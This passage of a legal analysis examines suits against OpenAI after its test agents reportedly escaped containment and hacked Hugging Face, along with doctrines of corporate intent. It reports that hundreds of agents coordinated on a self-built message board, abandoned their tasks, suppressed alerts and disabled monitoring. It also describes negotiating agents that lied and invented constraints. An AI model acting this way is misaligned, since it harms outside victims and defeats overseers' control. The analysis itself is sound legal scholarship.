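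The suit asks for injunctions and legal fees but not damages, which private plaintiffs cannot recover under the Unfair Competition Law. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing such access, directly or through its agents. If a court granted it with that wording, another attack that nobody at OpenAI knew about might not breach it. An order requiring particular safeguards would be easier to enforce. LASST also asks the court to prohibit unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which could apply more directly to OpenAI's testing methods.

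An OpenAI spokesperson called the attack a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the lawsuit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

### The attorney general's suit

The state is suing for public nuisance and under the Unfair Competition Law. In California, a nuisance is, broadly, something that injures health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended the attack. Public authorities can ask a court to order abatement, which requires the defendant to end the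 nuisance.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the way OpenAI tests its models is a nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because, according to the state, OpenAI used a flawed environment without proper oversight to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during experiments, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, which could matter more in a case about corporate intent.

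The state's nuisance claim faces a difficulty because the attack lasted about two and a half days and hit one company, while a nuisance usually continues and affects many people. The state answers that the danger persists. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it describes unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the RubyGems software repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites among the targets. The severity of most of the more than 80 incidents is unknown, and the state complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted documents.

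Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends beyond its traditional uses, such as pollution and blocked roads. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in homes, because they had promoted it while knowing of the hazard. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to the marketing of opioids, partly because the manufacturer did not control the drugs after selling them. That objection is much weaker in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI never sold the research model and ran the tests on its own systems.

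The unfair competition claim concerns deception as well as safety. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring, and the state says this was misleading. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a business practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, even if the company did not mean to. People at OpenAI made these statements, so the claim does not depend on what the agents wanted or knew. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

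Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take its profits from the allegedly risky conduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting eighty incidents would give $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, while counting each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack would give $1.75 million. In deception cases, California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement, which could produce a far larger total. An order to change its testing practices may still matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

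OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. The point about other labs could help OpenAI show that it followed normal industry practice, although courts can find a whole industry careless. It could also hurt OpenAI, which would find it difficult to call a danger unforeseeable if every major lab had identified it.

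The state's case hardly raises the question of group intent. Bonta could make nearly the same allegations about missing safeguards and misleading assurances if a single agent had broken into Hugging Face. The cooperation among hundreds of agents matters mainly because it made the attack more damaging and possibly harder to predict. OpenAI could argue that it expected, at worst, one agent to escape. But its staff had seen agents using a message board before the July tests, and a court may require only that some kind of break-in was foreseeable, even if the exact way the agents would organise it was not.

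### What AB 316 prevents a company from arguing

LASST expected OpenAI to argue that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. To block that argument, LASST relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The legislature passed the section as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature illustrates the law's purpose with an AI system that misdiagnoses a patient. Without the law, the defendant might say that the system had acted independently and that nobody else was responsible.

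The law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". OpenAI both developed and used its agents, so it is plainly the kind of defendant the legislature had in mind.

Under AB 316, the defendant can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability and evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault. According to a Senate analysis for the California Legislature, the bill's supporters amended it in September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defences. Mondaq's commentary *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the ban as narrow but targeted, which is about right, because the law removes one defence without making a company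 liable for everything its agents do.

OpenAI cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that its agents acted autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen that hundreds of separate agents would work together. These arguments may be hard to separate in practice, because much of the evidence for the second would concern the agents' autonomy. OpenAI could also point out that Hugging Face users' credentials were exposed on the internet before the attack. That might reduce any damages awarded to Hugging Face, but it matters much less in two suits that do not seek such damages.

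AB 316 also leaves LASST with the burden of proving knowledge, and denying that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in is different from blaming the AI. The law's ban on blaming the AI refers to "harm to the plaintiff". LASST is the plaintiff and alleges that it lost staff time, but the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the ban does not extend to harm suffered by somebody else. A court might reject such a literal reading, since LASST blames its own loss on the same attack, but the law would be much easier to apply if Hugging Face were suing.

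When several companies' agents interact, the law becomes less useful. In the hospital's case, firm C cannot defend itself by saying that its pricing agent acted autonomously, but it can say that it could not have foreseen what firm A's purchasing agent and firm B's logistics agent would do with the price. Firms A and B can make similar arguments. AB 316 permits all three, and all three might be true.

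Each firm might also try to blame another firm's agent. The ban seems to cover only AI that the defendant developed, modified or used, so firm A may be free to argue that firm C's agent caused the loss. It is debatable whether firm A "used" that agent, because firm B's agent called it. To reduce its share of the blame through comparative fault, firm A would have to show that firm C, and not just its agent, did something wrong, because the agent is not a person or entity in the legal sense.

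It is also uncertain whether an emergent group can itself count as an AI system under the law. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines an AI system as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce outputs. A group of agents might meet this definition, since a system can be machine-based even if nobody engineered it as a whole. But if the group is the relevant system, someone must still have developed, modified or used it. OpenAI developed and ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whereas none of the three firms in the hospital's case developed and ran the whole chain.

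No known suit has tested these questions. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Their lawyers include Tyler Whitmer, the founder of LASST. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and then lists other incidents, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. The incidents it opens with each involved the agents of only one of the five companies.

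### The dispute over the federal hacking law

Neither California suit relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, but lawyers began to debate it soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The statute makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it or, under a separate provision, recklessly cause damage. Victims who suffer enough loss can also sue.

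Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* finds nearly all of these elements in OpenAI's own announcement. The agents got into Hugging Face's computers without permission and took information. They also did it on purpose, if intent means pursuing a goal and does not require consciousness. The people at OpenAI, however, had tried to keep the models contained and had not told them to attack anyone. The article compares the exercise to a crash test, in which removing the brakes is not itself a crime, and concludes that OpenAI and its staff have a very good case against criminal responsibility.

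That assessment came within days of OpenAI's disclosure, before the company published its account of the warning signs in May and June. An accident during testing looks different if a similar one has already happened and the developer runs the test again. But the statute requires intentional access, and ignoring a warning is not the same as intending the accident that follows.

Another approach treats the agents as OpenAI's tools. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, describes this as straightforward when a person tells an agent to hack someone, because the person had the intent and the agent is no different from other hacking software. But the attack on Hugging Face did not start with such an instruction. Calling the agents tools may explain why their actions count as OpenAI's, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI intended them. Similarly, if someone's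 power drill slips and damages a neighbour's wall, they meant to use the drill but not to hit the wall.

The advisory also discusses less direct cases, in which a company gives a capable agent a broad task that foreseeably leads to unauthorised access, or the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have anticipated. Criminal intent is much harder to establish in the second case. The attack has features of both, because OpenAI told its agents to exploit the software in the test and they went on to attack an outside company. Alston & Bird adds that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. Both were present here, so the agents' behaviour was not entirely unpredictable, but it is still unclear whether foreseeing a risk of intrusion can amount to intending it.

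In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) are more confident that the CFAA could apply. They suggest that running a highly capable hacking model without its usual safeguards, and with a connection to outside networks, could be reckless. This fits the damage requirement in the CFAA's provision on reckless damage, but the provision also requires intentional access, which recklessness about the damage does not prove.

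Their two precedents are limited because both involve defendants who chose to access the computers, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen to access Hugging Face. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student released a program that spread across university, government and military computers and did far more damage than he planned. The court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter the computers, even though he hadn't meant to cause the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), Porsche chose to access cars by sending them a remote update, which allegedly damaged a car's system.

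A more recent civil case may help plaintiffs somewhat more. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shopped in customers' Amazon accounts, under both the CFAA and section 502. The court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. Alston & Bird point out that the court focused on Perplexity continuing after Amazon withdrew permission, not on whether a human directed each visit. But Perplexity designed its agent to use sites like Amazon and knew that Amazon objected, whereas OpenAI intended its agents to have no internet access.

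President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, tells the US attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues note that this includes using AI agents to access data unlawfully when someone then uses the data for a criminal or other unlawful purpose. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the order relies on existing crimes rather than creating new ones. The order does not settle the dispute. It could make prosecutors more interested in an attack like this one, but they would still have to prove intentional access.

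### Negligence and the missing plaintiff

A negligence claim would not require proof of intent. The general rule in section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Hugging Face could argue that a reasonably careful company would have secured Artifactory properly, monitored the agents' reasoning and delayed the July tests until it understood what had happened in June. Hugging Face would not need to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in, or that the agents shared a goal.

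Another set of incidents shows the difference from the CFAA more clearly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, the company attributed this to a configuration error that left some test environments connected to the internet, even though Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. Such a mistake is hard to describe as intentional access, but it could still be negligent.

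A negligence claim also faces an obstacle because of the type of loss. Above the Law reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace its secret keys and hire forensic specialists. These costs might count as purely economic loss, which claimants often cannot recover in negligence under California law. In a 2019 decision about a gas leak near Los Angeles, the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost income but suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face has a stronger position because the agents got into its own machines, but it is not certain that compromised software counts as damaged property.

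The hacking statutes allow a victim to recover costs such as investigation and repair, but they require knowledge or intent. Hugging Face might therefore have a recoverable loss under these statutes but be able to prove the required fault only under another kind of claim. It could plead both in case a court rejects one.

Only Hugging Face could easily bring these claims for its own losses. Bot Mutiny reports that Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because "the obvious potential plaintiff" was not acting, and attributed this to structural reasons. OpenAI and Hugging Face had announced in July that they were working together on the incident. Whatever its reasons, Hugging Face's absence means that LASST may lose on standing before a judge reaches the question of knowledge. The state's case is more secure because the attorney general needs no personal injury to sue, but its purpose is to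 protect the public. Neither suit is designed to compensate Hugging Face.

### A proposed federal liability rule

A draft federal law, the SAFE AI Act, could make some of these disputes unnecessary by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The lack of human intent that protects OpenAI under the CFAA would not protect it under this law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the act as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

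The rule's effect would depend on whether victims still had to prove carelessness. If they didn't, a company in Hugging Face's position would mainly need to show that the developer's models had attacked it and caused a loss. The rule fits that situation well because OpenAI developed all the models involved and the victim was an outsider. It fits the hospital's case less well because the three firms there may have built their agents on models from other developers, who had no say in how the agents were connected. Also, the pricing agent's quote was an action, but it was harmless until the other two agents acted on it.

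## Corporate intent: from Bank of New England to systems intentionality

Under a rule like the one in the SAFE AI Act, courts might not have to decide what a company knew or intended. They still have to decide this for most serious crimes and for LASST's main claim against OpenAI. If only AI agents knew what was happening, a court has no human mind to examine. Judges and scholars have found several ways to identify a mental state in a company, some of which depend less on individual employees than others.

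### Adding up what employees know

Collective knowledge is the doctrine that a company knows the sum of what its employees separately know. Its leading case, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), concerned cash withdrawals. American banks had to report every cash transaction over $10,000 to the government within 15 days. According to Judge Bownes's opinion, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from the same branch 31 times in 1983 and 1984. He would hand one teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and receive the total in a single bundle. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

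The crime required wilfulness, so prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew about the reporting requirement and meant to disobey it. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew it had to report such withdrawals if any employee knew this in the course of their job. The jurors could also combine employees' partial knowledge, so that if employee A knew one part of the requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would make it criminally liable for poor internal communication. The appeals court approved the instruction because large companies routinely divide up knowledge and should not be able to plead innocence on the ground that no single employee knew everything.

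The jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers. In a separate instruction, the judge had told the jurors that they must also find wilfulness, which collective knowledge alone did not establish. They needed to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference", judged by how it had trained its staff, checked their compliance and responded to warnings. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other staff suspected that he was a bookmaker.

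Knowledge and intent need separate treatment because facts can be combined in a way that intentions cannot. Suppose one employee knows a warehouse is full of solvent, and another knows the sprinklers are off. Anyone who put these facts together would see a fire risk, so it is at least reasonable to say the company had the information. But if the first wanted to save space and the second wanted to avoid water damage, their intentions do not combine into an intention to burn down the warehouse.

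Before the attack on Hugging Face, separate teams at OpenAI had seen agents using message boards, and whoever set up the tests knew which safeguards were missing. If this knowledge is pooled, OpenAI knew about a serious risk. It still did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, because pooling only combines what individual people knew, and nobody at OpenAI made that connection until after the attack.

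Hundreds of agents did have that fact. A court could fill the gap by treating them as employees for this purpose, but a company with thousands of agents would then "know" everything that any of them had written in a log, even if no human could have read it all in time. This pooled knowledge would also include many errors, such as the agents' belief that a grader read their transcripts.

### Courts that refused to pool knowledge

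Some American courts reject collective knowledge even for human employees. The contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, while also working for two companies on a project that involved recycling such material. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil statute that penalises contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment. The trial judge told the jurors to combine what all of SAIC's employees knew into one "collective pool of information". They found SAIC liable, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million.

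The appeals court set aside the False Claims Act verdict and ordered a new trial. Judge Tatel explained in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010) that the instruction let jurors find that SAIC knew its claims were false even if no one at the company knew about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if SAIC had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. In the court's view, this effectively imposed liability for negligence or honest mistake. Tatel also cited the court's 1996 decision in a case against Air France, which held that separate careless acts by employees cannot be combined into a wrongful corporate intent.

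Tatel distinguished the Bank of New England case partly by arguing that the intent there had depended on specific employees. This is debatable, since the jurors could also convict the bank for organisational indifference, and they acquitted both head tellers. His stronger argument is that the False Claims Act defines knowledge to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so courts do not need collective knowledge to hold a company liable when it keeps its employees uninformed.

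Under the decision, a plaintiff may still be able to prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness by showing that the contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false. A company that lets its agents exchange thousands of messages that no human reads has such a structure. But this approach works only where the law treats recklessness as a form of knowledge, so it would not help LASST's main claim if California courts follow *Global-Tech*.

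### A defence from cybernetics

In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a University of Chicago Law Review essay, Elliott defends a narrower form of the collective knowledge doctrine. Elliott accepts that the doctrine can catch innocent companies. For instance, a tax preparer might unknowingly file a false return because the one colleague who knew the figures were wrong was out sick. If a court simply added up what the two knew, it would find that their firm had knowingly filed a false return.

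Other scholars would avoid this result by requiring proof that the company was wilfully blind. Elliott finds this contradictory when applied to a company as a whole, because collective knowledge treats the company as already knowing the facts it is accused of avoiding.

Elliott's alternative comes from management cybernetics, a field founded by Stafford Beer that studies how large organisations regulate themselves. In Beer's model, one part of an organisation deals with the outside world, and a second part regulates the first by applying everyday rules. The first part produces more information than managers could absorb, so the second part has to discard most of it and leave managers only the exceptions. A thermostat similarly reduces every possible temperature to "too hot" or "too cold", which is enough to control a heater.

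Elliott would allow a collective knowledge instruction when a company's controls discard information that the law requires it to act on. The instruction would be used to show that the company had the information it needed to obey the law, but that its managers had built controls too crude to use it. The tax preparer would avoid liability if it could show that the colleague's silence was contrary to its policies and to the way it usually applied them.

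The bank is an imperfect example for this theory. Elliott says McDonough used different tellers, none of whom saw the total, but in Bownes's account a single teller handed him the whole sum on each visit. Someone at the bank had the information, and the bank still filed no report.

The theory fits a company's AI agents better. At OpenAI, the agents carried out the operations and the monitoring systems were supposed to regulate them. The agents wrote their plans in their reasoning, and OpenAI's current monitoring system would have caught those plans in time if it had been running. For crimes that involve no specific reporting duty, Elliott suggests looking at what similar firms do, how large and consistent the wrongdoing was, and how easily the company could have redesigned its controls to detect it. If the monitoring system was already available in July, switching it on would have been an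 easy change.

However, having inadequate controls is different from knowing about a crime. Elliott concedes that the instruction would not prove a mental state like a human defendant's, but argues that corporate criminal law exists to make companies prevent their own crimes. That is a good reason for a legislature to create an offence of failing to prevent a crime, but a weaker one for a court to read "knowingly" in an existing statute as "with poor controls".

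### Finding one responsible human

Most American prosecutions of companies use a simpler method called imputation, which treats one employee's state of mind as the company's. In *New York Central* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad whose manager had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The rule applies to employees of any rank, provided they acted within their authority and at least partly for the company's benefit. If an engineer at OpenAI had seen the agents break into Hugging Face and let them carry on, prosecutors might need only this rule.

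Nobody at OpenAI is known to have done that. The Supreme Court wrote of a company's "agents", but it meant people. Krook (2026) notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the law currently regards AI as software or property, incapable of a guilty mind. An AI agent therefore has no mental state, in the legal sense, for a court to impute to the company. A court can look to the people who deployed the agent, but it can impute only what they themselves knew or intended.

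English law traditionally identified a company only with its most senior people. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price, because the shop had run out of the cheaper packs and its manager had not noticed. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the shop manager was another person, because only those who represented the company's "directing mind and will", such as its directors, counted as Tesco itself.

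This test, known as identification, makes large companies harder to convict than small ones because their directors are further from daily operations. With AI agents, the distance can be even greater. At OpenAI, the on-call staff who dealt with the June message board were probably too junior to count under the test, so it would exclude the people who knew most.

In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, took a more flexible approach. Two investment managers had secretly used their company's money to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. The law required anyone who held such a stake to disclose it as soon as they knew about it. Lord Hoffmann asked whose knowledge was meant to count as the company's under that particular law, and concluded that it was the knowledge of the managers who bought the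 stake. Otherwise a company could avoid its duty to disclose by monitoring its investment managers as little as possible.

Applying the same reasoning to AI agents would be a much bigger step, because Lord Hoffmann was choosing among human beings, all of whom could know things in the ordinary legal sense. The argument for doing so is that a company could otherwise avoid a duty by not watching its agents. A court might conclude that a computer crime statute is meant to count the knowledge of whatever was operating the computer, including software, but judges may prefer to leave that decision to legislators.

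British legislators have instead widened the group of people whose crimes can be attributed to a company. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it, whatever their job title. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, extends the rule to all offences. This would make many human crimes easier to attribute to companies, but it would not cover a crime that only AI agents planned, because a senior manager must still have committed the offence with the mental state it requires.

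The 2023 Act also made it an offence for large organisations to fail to prevent fraud. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone in management knew about the fraud, and the company has a defence if it had reasonable prevention procedures. This resembles the offence Elliott's argument points towards. However, the fraud must be committed by an employee or another person acting for the company. If an AI agent deceives a customer and no human intended it, there may be no underlying fraud for the company to have failed to prevent.

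### Corporate culture in Australia

Australia's federal Criminal Code goes further than any of these rules by allowing prosecutors to prove fault from a company's culture. The Code treats a company as having the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove that it did so through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or by showing that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" or failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture covers attitudes, policies, rules and practices in the whole company or in the part where the offence happened.

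Evidence that a company put growth ahead of safety, as California alleges OpenAI did, would be directly relevant under such a provision. A prosecutor could point to understaffed safety teams, ignored alerts or bonuses for launching quickly, without having to find anyone who knew about a particular attack.

The culture provisions, however, deal only with the mental part of an offence. For the physical part, such as accessing a computer, the Code attributes to the company what its employees, agents and officers do, and it is doubtful that "agents" includes software. Prosecutors might argue that the company itself did the act by running the program. They have rarely used the culture provisions even against ordinary companies, so there is little case law.

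### Reading intention from a company's systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, developed a theory called systems intentionality, under which a company's systems, policies and practices show its state of mind. *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality* (Bant and Faugno, 2024) presents the theory and the culture provisions as tools for regulators. The theory focuses on what a company repeatedly does, which is usually easier to prove than its attitudes.

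As Bant explains in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025), systems exist for a purpose, so a company that adopts one intends at least the conduct the system coordinates. Whether it also intends the results depends on how the system is built and how it works over time. The company presumably knows the system's critical features too, because otherwise the system's success would be a coincidence. If the company claims the outcome was an accident or a mistake, it should have to prove it.

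Bant illustrates this with a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. An observer would naturally conclude that the cook meant to make pancakes. The cook could rebut that conclusion by showing that a normally reliable food processor had broken down or that a relative had sabotaged the mixture. But if the cook keeps producing pancakes and changes nothing, the excuse stops being believable. Leaving out a step and failing to correct an error both count as evidence of intention.

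Under Bant's theory of systems intentionality, a company is responsible for the processes it deploys, whether people or machines carry them out. Bant therefore sees little point in searching for a guilty human behind an automated process. A court can examine the default settings and limits that the company chose. Bant has also applied the theory to Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used averaged income data to demand repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Officials had chosen to use averages, so an intention is fairly easy to find in that system.

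AI agents are harder to fit into Bant's account, which assumes that code has no autonomy in making decisions. OpenAI's agents abandoned their assigned tasks and built a message board no one had asked for, so their conduct is less reliable evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

The theory gained some authority in August 2024, when the High Court of Australia decided *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a case about a vocational college. The government paid students' tuition fees directly to the college, and the students took on a debt. The college had removed enrolment safeguards that reduced the risk of people enrolling without understanding what they had signed up for, or staying enrolled in a course that did not suit them. According to JWS's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*, the consumer regulator alleged that the college had obtained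 about $54 million for such students.

All seven judges found that the college had acted unconscionably, a civil wrong under Australian consumer law. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* notes that the finding did not require evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer. The court also held a senior executive liable as an accessory because he knew the essential facts.

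Two of the judges separately adopted reasoning close to Bant's. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, and that systems are "inherently purposive". Justice Edelman called the approach systems liability, and explained that the law attributes intention to a company as though its system were a natural person. Bant says two other judges arguably endorsed the relevant part of Gordon's reasoning, but accepts that the endorsement was partial because the court was deciding a particular dispute. The case was civil, so it does not establish that prosecutors can prove criminal intent in the same way.

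Edelman described systems that a company had built with the authority of its senior people, while Gordon accepted that a system can also develop organically, as a practice. Bant prefers Gordon's broader view, because otherwise senior people could escape liability by staying ignorant of what their company routinely does. The difference matters a great deal for emergent groups. No senior person at OpenAI authorised the message board, so it would probably not count as part of OpenAI's system on Edelman's description, though it might on Gordon's if OpenAI had tolerated it for long enough.

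### A company with many agents and weak controls

A hypothetical retailer runs 500 agents to negotiate with suppliers. It tells them to cut costs and gives them a shared folder, which no human reads. One agent finds that suppliers lower their prices when it falsely claims to have a better offer, and it saves the tactic in the folder. Within a month, most of the other agents use it. Nobody at the retailer told them to lie or knew they were lying.

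Imputation and identification fail here because no employee had a guilty mind. Pooling employees' knowledge adds nothing if none of them knew any part of what was happening. Systems intentionality starts with the arrangement the retailer chose, which measured savings and shared tactics automatically but had no check on whether the agents' statements were true. In the first month, the retailer could plausibly say that the lying was a mistake. If suppliers then complained and the retailer kept the same arrangement for another year, the lying would look more like something it intended.

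The theory seems convincing in this example because the lies were repeated and benefited the company, which could have stopped them. It is less convincing for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI gained nothing from the break-in and had tried to keep its agents apart and offline. The college had removed its safeguards in a way that increased its income, whereas OpenAI left safeguards out to measure what its models could do. These facts support a claim of mistake. But OpenAI resumed testing despite the earlier warnings, which suggests it was willing to run a known risk.

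Even if a court accepted all of this, it would have found something closer to recklessness than to an intention to attack Hugging Face. Bant's distinction between intending a system and intending its results allows that conclusion. Requiring the company to prove its mistake is also hard to reconcile with the prosecution's burden of proof, so the theory is easier to use in civil cases, such as the one against the college.

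### Treating intent as a legal tool

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that courts do not need a new theory of the corporate mind, because legal intent has never been simply a matter of what someone was thinking. In contract law, a person who signs an agreement to sell a farm can be bound by it even if they privately meant it as a joke. Companies can make binding contracts through software without a human reviewing each one. In criminal law, juries infer intent from conduct. On this view, intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, and a court can treat an agent's behaviour as intentional for one purpose without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

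Gervais and Nay would always place responsibility on a human or a company. They separate attribution (whose conduct something is) from status (who counts as a legal person). They cite a case in which a US appeals court treated the output of TikTok's recommendation algorithm as TikTok's own expression, without having to treat the algorithm as a person. They would also hold companies to the ordinary rule that someone who gives an agent wide discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it.

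They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional:

- how far it acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- how difficult its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

Two experiments support the first two factors. In one, an agent had to build a web server while the researchers introduced failures such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, it sometimes failed but never switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times. Much like the retailer's agents, they invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

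These results are more useful as evidence of what companies should expect than of intent. A company that knows its negotiating agents may lie will find it harder to argue that the lying was unforeseeable. However, the first experiment is a poor guide to how groups behave, because it involved one agent at a time. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped pursuing their own tasks once they joined the message board, so an agent that keeps to its goal when alone may not do so in a group.

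For criminal cases, Gervais and Nay mostly rely on recklessness. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal laws, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company might be reckless in deploying a powerful system without adequate safeguards, even if nobody foresaw the exact harm. If it deliberately avoided testing how the system behaves under stress, a court might infer that it was aware of the risk. Recklessness could fit OpenAI's decision to resume testing, but it does not satisfy statutes that require knowledge or intent.

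Critics could object that the five factors turn fault into strict liability. Gervais and Nay treat an agent's opaque behaviour and dangerous setting as reasons to find intent more readily, though neither is evidence that anyone intended harm. They also suggest that courts could lower the standard of proof when a company cannot explain what its system did. A careful company whose agent behaved inexplicably in a hospital could then be treated as though it had meant the result.

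Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, argues that courts and legislators, uncomfortable with the idea that companies are moral agents, have twisted crimes of intent into vicarious or strict liability when the defendant is a company, and that this erodes the principle that criminal punishment is for the blameworthy. Rich proposes looking instead for genuine recklessness in a company's structure.

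Gervais and Nay warn that stretching mens rea too far would damage the credibility of criminal law, and they want criminal charges to remain a last resort. For civil claims, they are more willing to accept something close to strict liability, backed by compulsory insurance or compensation funds. This is a defensible way to pay victims, but "strict liability" would be a clearer name for it than "intent."

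### Why these theories need a single organisation

The doctrine of collective knowledge combines what the employees of one company know, and under the Australian provisions a court looks for a culture within one company. Elliott's approach assumes that somebody was in a position to design the controls. Gervais and Nay's approach requires an identifiable principal. A court could attribute each agent's conduct to its own principal, but that would not mean anyone intended the combined result.

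Bant's theory is the broadest, because it can treat several companies as parts of one system. If a parent company sets the policies that its subsidiaries carry out, their conduct could show what the parent intended. Bant extends this to looser networks of independent companies that coordinate their business, but the companies must still be following a common arrangement that at least one of them has adopted.

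In the hospital's case, no firm adopted the arrangement that caused the loss. Firm A might know how much the hospital can afford, firm B which deliveries it has promised, and firm C that its quotes are unreliable for large orders. A single company with all three facts might have foreseen the loss, but the law has no rule for combining the knowledge of three separate firms. Conspiracy and complicity can link separate defendants, but they generally require an agreement or an intention to help. The hospital would still have lost the $900,000 even if each firm had had a careful culture and sensible controls.

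## When a chain of agents commits a crime nobody ordered

Criminal law has long dealt with groups whose members each do part of a crime and may belong to different organisations, mainly through the doctrines of conspiracy, complicity, common purpose and innocent agency. Courts developed all four for human beings. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook examines how well these doctrines work when the group consists largely of AI agents, mostly under UK law.

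In Krook's multi-agent scenario, a user gives a task to an agent, which recruits other agents, which may recruit more. The agents may come from several AI companies, and some hire people through online labour platforms. Krook compares the structure to a criminal organisation with isolated cells, because one branch may have no information about the others.

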